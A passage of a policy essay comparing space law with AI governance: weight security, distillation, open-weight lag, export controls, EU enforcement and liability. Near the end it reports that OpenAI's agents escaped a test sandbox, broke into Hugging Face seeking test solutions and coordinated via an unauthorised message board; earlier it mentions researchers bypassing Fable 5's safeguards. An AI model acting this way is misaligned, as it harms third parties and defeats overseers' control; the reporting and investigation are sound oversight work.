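Someone who steals a model's weights will not apply for a licence, so the licence has to bind whoever holds them lawfully. Its security conditions need to apply before training ends, because the finished model can be stolen from then on. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, and the EU AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. As the Miqu leak showed, the conditions also have to cover customers and cloud companies that hold a copy. A competent company can probably guard against a careless employee or an ordinary criminal, but keeping out a foreign intelligence service is much harder, and the regulator would need help from its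 own country's security agencies.

An AI treaty would also need its own rule on security. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes a state responsible for breaches of the treaty, but the treaty has no rule about guarding equipment against theft. If an AI treaty required states to license developers but not to make them protect their weights, a preventable theft might not put the company or its home state in breach.

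### Models trained on another model's answers

A rival can approach a model's abilities without having its weights. In distillation, developers collect a strong model's answers and train another model on them. It is a standard way to make smaller models that cost less to run. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this with OpenAI's o1 model. They selected about 5,000 of its answers, built 10,750 bilingual examples and used them to train an Alibaba model further.

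The US government says that Chinese companies have done this on a much larger scale and in breach of the American developers' terms. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Anthropic made similar allegations about seven laboratories in China, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. China's Commerce Ministry called the US claims groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that American developers also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies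 (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the copied answers helped. Developers train the largest models on trillions of tokens of ordinary text, so billions of tokens of answers could improve a model already trained this way but could hardly replace that training. The Reuters review found that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. Distillation may still shorten the time a follower needs to catch up, and the American agencies believe it does.

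The company that trains the new model is itself a developer, and its own state could license it before training starts, as a space regulator would license a company that had built a satellite to a foreign design. The original developer's home state can only require that developer to watch for customers who collect answers in bulk. So the two governments have to cooperate. NDTV reports that American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. The Chinese side said it was open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

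### How long a head start lasts

A licence that binds only the leading firms keeps a dangerous ability out of general circulation until a developer it doesn't cover publishes weights with the same ability. Epoch AI and AISI have measured how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which is a rough guide to how long that takes.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates how far these models trail the frontier in general ability, using Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. In May 2026, Epoch found that open-weight models released since January had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. An 8-point gap is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so the lag looks longer when measured by one company's progress.

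AISI tested hacking ability with 70 short tasks and with simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated corporate network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

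| Published | Who measured | What they tested | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

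The tests differ too much to show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. According to *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, public tests may instead understate the lag by almost a factor of two, since open models do worse on tests whose questions their developers have never seen. According to the same post, some testers may also run open models through outside hosting companies that degrade them, which would exaggerate the lag. Doubling Epoch's four-month estimate gives eight months, and none of the estimates here reaches a year.

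In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, equivalents would appear between August and November, though AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. In late October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, could produce working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by working from security fixes that developers had published but that had not yet reached users.

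A few months help more against some dangers than others. Software companies can repair many flaws in that time if they have early access to the strongest closed models. Defences against a new biological weapon take much longer to build, and AISI says its figures apply only to hacking. A licence that covers internal use also gives somewhat more time than the table shows, because the table's lags start at public release and a developer usually has its model for some time before that.

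The lag also depends on which developers need a licence. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so the figures roughly show how long an American licence would protect anyone if China did not join. If China licensed releases too, the lag would last until a developer outside both countries caught up. Nobody has measured that directly. Mistral is a plausible candidate to catch up first, but Lautier places its Large 4 model only fifth among open-weight models on a general index.

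### The case for publishing weights

A ban on publishing any model weights would take away large benefits. AISI, which worries about misuse, also relies on open weights for some of its own safety research. It notes that organisations can run a published model on their own machines without sending data to the developer, adapt it to their work, and keep using a version that the developer can't change or withdraw. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimates that a hacking test that used 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, a closed model, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which are both open-weight.

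A published model also makes a country without a frontier developer less dependent on foreign companies and their governments. Mistral markets Large 4 this way, as "sovereign AI". The country can examine a published model itself, whereas with a hosted model it has to rely on what the developer's home state will share. But there is no central log of how people use a published model's copies.

Open weights can help defenders too. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the research organisation SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because attackers can change tactics within a week and a hospital cannot adapt that quickly.

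Both have a point, but the disagreement matters mainly for a small number of models. Most published models give an attacker nothing they couldn't already get. The regulator could compare each proposed release with the strongest models whose weights are already public, and require a full review only if the new model is much stronger in one of the listed dangerous abilities. A company publishing a better translation model would then have little to do to comply.

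### What a release licence can require

The best reply to all these difficulties is that a state can license a release in advance, as it would a launch. But a space regulator can still order an operator to move a satellite or switch it off after launch, whereas every condition that matters for a release has to apply beforehand. The state could require the developer to submit the final version for testing with its safeguards removed. It could also require the developer to offer the model as a hosted service for some months before release, so that defenders can use it and officials can watch how people misuse it.

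Hosted models are easier to control than published ones, because the developer controls the weights much as an operator controls a satellite. The developer may run thousands of copies in several countries, but its engineers can update or withdraw all of them, and its home state can order them to do so. The US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 concerned access to a hosted model. The developer keeps this control as long as the weights stay secure and unpublished. An Article VI duty for hosted models would therefore be close to the original, while for published models it would only require the developer to decide carefully, once, whether to publish.

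### Export controls on weights

Governments have also tried to control weights as they control weapons parts. In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly concerned chips but also required export licences for the weights of some models. It covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but let companies from the United States and 18 allied countries move them more freely. The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open model, because a foreign buyer could download the open one instead.

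The rule never worked in practice, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, arguing that the rule would stifle innovation and damage relations with countries that faced limits. A new rule formally rescinded it in November 2026 (Legal 500, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026) and took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), presented the new rule as a measure on chips and servers. One of its main licence requirements applies to data centres that provide Chinese customers, among others, with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). That could hinder a company that wants to train a large model, but someone who already has the weights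 of Mistral Large 4 needs only a handful of processors to run it.

Extending export controls to published weights would be difficult in the United States. The controls exempt published software, as LawAI describes, and constitutional law could be another obstacle. In the 1990s the government treated strong encryption software as a munition, and supporters of the encryption program PGP exported its source code by printing it in a book. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was protected speech. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Whether model weights, which are long lists of numbers, count as speech is an open question.

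The idea still suits closed weights that pass between known companies, such as when a developer places a copy with a cloud provider in another country. The developer could be required to notify its home state and get approval before each transfer. The state would have a register of all lawful holders and where they keep the weights, although it could not register every copy. Other parties could ask to see which countries were on the list without seeing the weights. After a leak, investigators would start from that list, and if each holder's copy had a different watermark, they could use it to decide which holder to question first.

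## Controlling AI services sold across borders

Many of a frontier AI developer's customers live under governments that have no part in licensing it. A receiving state, where people use a company's service or suffer harm from it, cannot enter the developer's offices or give orders to its engineers. Satellite broadband companies also sell across borders, but they cannot lawfully serve a customer without a terminal (a small dish) on the receiving state's territory and permission to use radio frequencies, both of which that state controls.

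### Frequencies and terminals

A terminal sends signals to the satellite, so it is a radio transmitter, and every state decides who may transmit on its territory. The international coordination described earlier protects a satellite's signals from interference but does not entitle the operator to serve anyone. The operator also needs national approval before it transmits into a country, as Tech Policy Press' *Global fight over who governs communications satellites heats up* explains. A government can refuse or attach conditions, such as a fee or a local subsidiary. The terminal is also a physical product that customs officers can stop and police can look for on roofs.

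Both controls can be evaded. Starlink is illegal in Iran, but smugglers have brought in an estimated 50,000 terminals (Tirone, 2026, *Russia, Iran accuse Elon Musk's Starlink of violating international law*). Deutschlandfunk's *Iran nutzte amerikanisches "Starlink"-Satellitensystem bei Angriffen auf US-Truppen* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the US government smuggled in thousands of terminals after the protests of January 2026.

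The Radio Regulations Board, the ITU body that deals with such disputes, has been considering Iran's complaint since March 2023. It addressed its decisions to Norway, which had filed Starlink's frequencies, and to the United States. According to the ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services*, the Board decided that an operator able to locate its terminals must disable those that work without local permission, even if the complaining government cannot find them itself. Norway replied that its operator could not practicably check every terminal. The Board pointed out that Starlink had recently located and disabled more than 2,500 terminals in another area. In March 2026 the Board found that Norway had broken ITU rules, but concluded that it had no power to suspend the satellites' frequencies as a penalty. The United States says the Board is exceeding its mandate, and Iran has still not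 got the terminals switched off.

### What a hosted model needs

Customers can use a hosted AI model through a browser on a phone or laptop, so the model needs no frequency or terminal of its own. Their requests travel over an ordinary internet connection to a server that may be in a third country, and nothing passes through customs. The developer needs no office or staff in the receiving state. It may not know that it has users there, because other companies can build the model into their own products through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also resell access.

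The government can tell internet providers to block the developer's website, but the block will miss many resellers and anyone who uses a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country. The developer has much more control because it can stop a hosted model everywhere at once. In June 2026, the US government made one developer do this.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. It offered Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. President Trump had signed his order on voluntary pre-release checks a week earlier. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*,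 a Fox Business article, cites sources who said the government had described Anthropic's release as the order's first test case.

Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and their report reached the government. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He forbade the company to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties (News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), reprinting a Bloomberg report). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

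Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the country. The same night, the company announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was switching both models off for every customer. Its older models stayed available.

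On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the organisations that regained access as American. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on Fable 5, and users around the world regained access the next day.

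Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger, and the two sides have described it very differently. Administration officials told Fox Business that the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's stronger model, and that the company had dismissed their warnings. A source close to Anthropic said that officials had asked the company, without giving details, to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that the company had never refused to fix anything. In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the export-control bureau BIS, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026).

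According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. The company says that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. It argued that if a finding this narrow justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything. It still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic was testing its own product, and neither the Amazon report nor the government's evaluation appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether the order was proportionate.

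### Whether answering a question is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Kessler confirmed that such a letter needs no formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds. A 2018 statute lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation lets it require a licence where an export might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

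The law firm says that using those grounds against every foreigner in the world is unprecedented. It also doubts that letting someone use a hosted model counts as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. Congress is considering a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought BIS lacked that power.

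The government's best argument combines "deemed exports" with distillation. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Because distillation passes on some of a model's abilities, access might amount to a slow release of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this a stretch, because users never see the weights or the code. It compares the model to compiled software, the form of a program that a computer runs. The rules on deemed exports exclude compiled software, even though engineers can, with difficulty, recover something like the source code from it. The essay also considers the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's suggestion that individual answers might count as controlled technology, but notes that Lutnick's letter was about the models.

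No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. If the government issued a similar letter, a developer would have to either comply at once or risk prosecution while the courts considered it.

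### Who felt the effect

The order shows that a home state can stop a hosted model worldwide within hours, without a treaty or another government's help. It worked because Anthropic held the weights and obeyed immediately. The same order would have had no effect on a model whose weights were already public, and would have worked more slowly on a company that resisted.

It is a poor model of the Article VI duty, though, because that duty requires a home state to supervise its companies partly for the benefit of other states. Here the US government wanted to keep an ability away from foreigners, and foreign users lost the models without warning. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. The French AI and Digital Council's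 *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) called for less dependence on foreign technology. Shamir's *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) describes how politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands joined that call.

A future order could cut off only foreigners. American customers also lost the models in June, which gave them a reason to press for the models' return. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's new ID checks for Claude won't save Fable 5* reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy that month so that it could ask users for official identity documents in certain circumstances. A developer that routinely checked identity could obey an order against foreigners and keep serving Americans. The government could also ignore nationality and approve customers by name, as it did for Mythos 5 on 26 June. Axios' *Trump administration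 lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 that same week to only a small set of approved customers, after a government request but without a formal order. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has tools to limit the spread of their models.

### Conditions for entering a market

A state can't recall a foreign model, but it can set conditions for companies that want to sell in its market. The EU AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the Union's market, wherever the company has its seat. A Californian developer that sells its model in the Union without an office there therefore has the same duties on paper as the French developer Mistral. For AI systems, meaning products built on models, the Act also covers foreign companies if people in the Union use the system's output.

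Under Article 54, a provider based outside the Union must appoint an authorised representative inside it, by written mandate, before putting a general-purpose model on the market. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the required technical documents and keeps a copy for ten years. It also answers the AI Office's requests, and the Office may contact the representative instead of the provider. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the Office why. The exemption for freely licensed models, described earlier, also applies here.

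This gives European officials someone to write to and documents they can obtain, but nothing to seize, since the fines fall on the developer. The developer also chooses its representative and presumably pays it, much as a shipowner pays a classification society, so a representative that resigns loses a client. Specialist firms already sell the service. Andreas Mätzler, who founded one of them, describes the AI Office's early supervision as very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

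The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The 3 per cent limit is the higher one when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

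By early December 2026 the Commission had requested information from AI companies, but it does not seem to have fined any developer under these rules or restricted a model. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Mätzler (Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Some questions concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. Others went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the Office (Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies questioned after their models attacked other firms during tests (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen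 KI-Angriffen*).

Four months is a short time for a small regulator to build a case. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The Commission can also pressure the companies that bring AI services to users. Since 2 December the AI Act has banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. On the first day of the ban, the Commission used a separate law on online platforms to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The makers of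 these apps may be small and hard to find, but Apple and Google have offices and large revenues in Europe. This approach works less well for a leading chatbot, which people can open in a browser without an app store.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy tried a national ban before the AI Act existed. At the end of March 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting the data it trained on and did not check users' ages. OpenAI had appointed a representative in the EU but had no office there, yet it blocked Italian users itself within about a day because it faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its turnover under European privacy law.

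The service returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had published more about its use of data, added an age check and given Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. The Garante won these concessions in four weeks, and some of them benefited people in other countries.

The ban did much less to stop Italians using AI. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on the code-sharing site GitHub. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians made more use of tools for bypassing internet blocks. Programmers probably know these tools better than most people, so the ban may have kept many ordinary users off ChatGPT for the whole month. But anyone determined to misuse the model could have reached it as easily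 as the programmers did.

The Garante had less success with the owners of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, who had told the regulator that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. It ordered a block on the chatbot in January 2025. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but DeepSeek had published the weights of its main model, so any other company could offer the same model to Italians.

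The two cases differed mostly because OpenAI wanted to keep selling in Italy and the rest of the EU, where other privacy regulators were watching. Blocking a service gives a regulator leverage over a company that wants to keep selling there, but it is a weak way to keep a dangerous ability out of a country, whichever of the two companies is blocked.

### What a small state can get

A small state with no frontier developer has the same legal right as the EU to block services, set conditions and impose fines, but its market gives a company far less reason to obey. Suppose a developer has a turnover of €20 billion, of which €20 million comes from a country of a few million people. A fine copied from the EU's could reach €600 million, or 30 years of the developer's sales there. The developer would leave rather than pay, and the country would have trouble collecting from a company with no assets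 on its territory. A condition that cost the developer €50 million a year would also drive it out.

If a fifth of the same developer's turnover came from the EU, the maximum fine would equal less than two months of its European sales. The developer would do better to pay or comply than to leave the EU market. The percentages are invented, but the gap between the two cases is realistic.

| Approach | What the state's power depends on | What a small state gets |
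|---|---|---|
| Licensing satellite broadband | Control of frequencies and terminals | Strong rights, if the operator agrees to disable illegal terminals |
| Blocking an AI service | Internet providers and app stores | A quick measure that determined users get round, and its own people lose the service |
| Setting its own conditions and fines | The developer's sales in the country | Little, because the developer can leave |
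| Joining a common market rule | The combined sales of all members | Much more power, but only one voice in using it |
| Requiring a local representative | The developer's willingness to appoint one | A contact and some documents at low cost |
| Asking the home state to act | Goodwill, or a treaty | Nothing it can insist on at present |

A small EU member such as Malta already benefits from a common rule. A small state outside the EU could recognise the EU's decisions, so that a developer barred from the European market would also lose its right to sell in that state. Many countries with small medicines agencies already rely on approvals by larger agencies. Recognition would cost little and place no new requirements on the developer, but the small state would have to accept rules it did not help write.

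A government that sets conditions on access also risks a dispute with the developer's home state. In June 2025 Canada dropped its digital services tax days after Trump broke off trade talks over it, and Canada's economy is much larger than most. A small state would find it still harder to resist American pressure over an AI company, even if its legal position were sound.

An alternative helps a state in any such negotiation. Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) reports a proposal that the EU, Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain pool their computing capacity. A small state could join for a fraction of the cost of building its own data centre. It can also run a published model on its own machines if it accepts being some months behind the frontier.

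Uganda took 24 hours to get illegal Starlink terminals switched off, while Iran had achieved nothing after more than two years of effort, according to a headline in Space Intel Report. The technology was the same in both countries, so the difference probably lay in how willing the company and the governments behind it were to help. An AI treaty could make such help mandatory. If a receiving state asked for a hosted model to stop serving its territory, the home state would have to order the developer to block access from there. Developers can already do this roughly, using internet addresses and payment details, as OpenAI did in Italy.

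The strongest objection to this right is that governments would use it to censor. Protesters in Iran relied on Starlink when the authorities cut off other communications, and few democracies would want to order a company to disconnect them. A treaty could require the home state to act only against models that the receiving state has refused under published safety rules, and let it decline requests that are really meant to silence opponents. The two governments would then argue about the motive, and without an arbitrator the home state would usually win, as Norway and the United States have so far over Starlink.

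Small states would also gain from a rule about withdrawal. The United States gave other governments no notice in June, and a sudden cut could badly hurt hospitals or ministries that depend on a single foreign model. A home state could promise to warn receiving states before it withdraws a hosted model, or within a day of doing so in an emergency, and to treat their users no worse than its own unless it gives reasons. Washington might accept the notice rule more readily than the equal-treatment rule, since export controls are meant to treat foreigners differently.

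## Tracing harm and deciding who answers for it

A receiving state that cannot stop a foreign AI service may still want compensation for harm the service does. Space law covers compensation in a separate treaty, the Liability Convention of 1972, which expands the short rule in Article VII into a claims procedure. *Autonomizing Outer Space* (Li, 2025) counts 100 states that had ratified it by November 2024. They have hardly used it, and the only payment came after a crash in which everyone knew whose satellite had fallen.

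### How the Liability Convention works

A launching state's liability depends on where the damage happens. The *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), published in the Irish Treaty Series, makes the state "absolutely liable" if its space object harms people or property on the ground, or an aircraft in flight. The claimant has to show that there was damage and whose object caused it, but not that anyone was careless. The launching state can reduce what it owes only by proving gross negligence or deliberate harm on the claimant's side, and it loses even that defence if its own activity broke international law. The usual justification for so strict a rule is that people on the ground have no part in the flight and no way to avoid it.

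If a space object damages another state's object in orbit, the launching state pays only if it or "persons for whom it is responsible" were at fault. A company's carelessness can therefore count against its state. However, the Convention does not define fault, and Li says lawyers have long complained that it sets no standard of care.

The Convention defines damage as death, injury, other harm to health, or loss of or damage to property. Lawyers disagree about whether this includes indirect losses. A launching state owes nothing under the Convention to its own nationals or to foreigners who take part in the launch.

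Only states can claim under the Liability Convention. An injured person's own state may claim first, then the state where the harm happened, then the state where the person permanently lives. If none of them claims, the person gets nothing under the Convention but can still sue in the launching state's courts. The claimant state has a year from the accident, or from learning whose object it was, to present its claim through diplomats. If the two governments cannot settle within a further year, either can demand a Claims Commission, normally of three members. Its award is binding only if both governments have agreed that it will be; otherwise they must consider it in good faith. When Ireland ratified, it promised to treat awards as binding towards any state that made the same promise, but most parties have not done so.

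### Two accidents and one payment

The Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, fell out of orbit on 24 January 1978 and broke up over Canada, scattering debris across parts of the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. Canadian teams searched for the debris until October. According to the claim in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), all but two of the fragments they recovered were radioactive, some lethally.

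The operation cost nearly 14 million Canadian dollars, of which Canada claimed $6,041,174.70. *After the Fall* (Schwartz and Berlin, 1982) explains that Canada left out the staff and equipment it would have paid for anyway, and asked for no interest. In April 1981, more than three years after the crash, the Soviet Union agreed to pay $3 million, about half the claim and a fifth of the cost. The settlement did not expressly acknowledge liability. Li found no other formal claim under the Convention up to November 2024.

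Canada's legal argument matters for AI because the debris had injured nobody and hit no building. Canada argued that radioactive material had made part of its territory unfit for use, that this was "damage to property", and that searching and cleaning up were reasonable steps to limit the damage. It also argued that the satellite's intrusion alone violated its sovereignty. Schwartz and Berlin considered that claim extremely weak under general law and thought the Convention also excluded it. The governments settled, so no tribunal ruled on either argument.

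The other accident happened in orbit on 10 February 2009, when Iridium 33, a working American communications satellite, collided with Cosmos 2251, a dead Russian military satellite, about 800 km above Siberia. The *2009 Iridium-Cosmos Collision Fact Sheet* (Weeden, 2010) reports that the US military had catalogued 1,875 pieces of debris larger than 10 cm by September 2010. A claimant would have had to prove fault. Russia blamed Iridium for not moving its satellite, and pointed out that no rule required Russia to dispose of a dead one. Iridium replied that it had no duty to move its satellite, even if it had known a collision was coming.

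Nobody recovered anything under the Convention. The Space Review's *Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 three years later* attributes this to conflicting information and a lack of tracking data, which left neither side able to prove fault. Weeden writes that both countries' militaries had accurate data that would have shown the satellites passing very close, but that neither screened this pair. If he is right, the evidence existed, but no rule said who had to look at it. (He also writes that no state had ever formally invoked the Convention, but Canada's claim cites it by name.) The launching state of Iridium 33 was also unclear, because a Russian rocket had carried it from Kazakhstan for an American company and nobody had registered it with the UN.

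An AI rule based on fault would probably cause the same kind of stalemate unless the treaty also listed what a careful developer has to do. Li adds that when AI controls a space object and the software itself chose the harmful act, the state can argue that it breached no standard of care. Absolute liability avoids that argument, but the claimant still has to prove who ran the system.

### Who holds the evidence

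Canada knew from the start that the satellite was Soviet. The Soviet Union had reported the launch to the UN, and American instruments tracked the satellite's descent. President Carter telephoned Pierre Trudeau, the Canadian prime minister, 14 minutes after the instruments confirmed its re-entry. One of the fragments had Cyrillic lettering. But Canada lacked information about the reactor. It asked the Soviet ambassador on the day of the crash and did not receive its most useful answers until 31 May, more than four months later.

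With AI, the outside evidence is much thinner. An agent that breaks into a computer system leaves traces in the victim's logs, which can show what it did but rarely whose agent it was. The agent's instructions, its reasoning and the commands it ran would settle this, but those records belong to whoever was running the model.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models got out of a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face because they had inferred that it might hold the solutions to the test.

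Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, a few days after it detected and responded to an intrusion. The company knew that an autonomous agent system had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. But according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, it could not tell which model the attackers had used, or whether that model was hosted or open-weight.

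OpenAI (2026) named itself as the source on 21 July, five days after that disclosure. It says its security team had independently noticed the unusual activity. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, reports that OpenAI worked out it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

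Five days is quick for a hacking investigation, which can take months, but it depended on OpenAI keeping logs, reading them and admitting its agents' role. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on. The agents had also used accounts on four other online services, two of them only to read data. OpenAI found these cases during its own review and said it was contacting the services' owners, so a company with weaker defences than Hugging Face might have learned of an intrusion only from OpenAI.

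OpenAI then asked two outside organisations to examine what the agents had done: METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that they worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days. They say that, apart from exceptions they note, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They established that the agents had coordinated the attack through an unauthorised message board.

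The outside review did not cover the period in which the agents' behaviour developed, though. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for an analysis only of events between 7 and 13 July. But OpenAI itself traced the behaviour back to May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

METR has since called for fuller investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the investigators would try to establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning changed, and whether the agents deceived people or would have gone further in other circumstances. They would also look for particular training runs that had reinforced the behaviour, and judge whether the developer's remedy would work. METR thinks this could take weeks or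 months, but that a narrower inquiry could publish basic facts sooner.

A foreign government could answer almost none of these questions by itself. If the attackers had been running an open-weight model on their own machines, even the model's developer would have had no record of its use. Hugging Face would have had the same logs and been just as uncertain, and nobody would have come forward on 21 July. Investigators sometimes identify human hackers through payments, reused tools or mistakes, and might do so here, but a treaty can't rely on that.

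For hosted models and agents that a developer runs itself, aviation offers a usable substitute for radar. Aircraft carry recorders. Under International Civil Aviation Organization rules, the state where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the states of registry, operation, design and manufacture may send representatives. An AI treaty could require developers to keep agents' logs for a fixed period and to preserve the model after a serious incident. OpenAI did something similar when it deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved in the July incident. The treaty could also give the victim's state the right to join the inquiry.

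Developers would still have a motive to lose embarrassing logs, so the treaty should put the burden of proof on them. Similarly, under the EU's revised directive on defective products, which covers software and is due to apply from 9 December 2026, a court presumes that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose evidence the court ordered it to produce.

### The Medicare files under four rules

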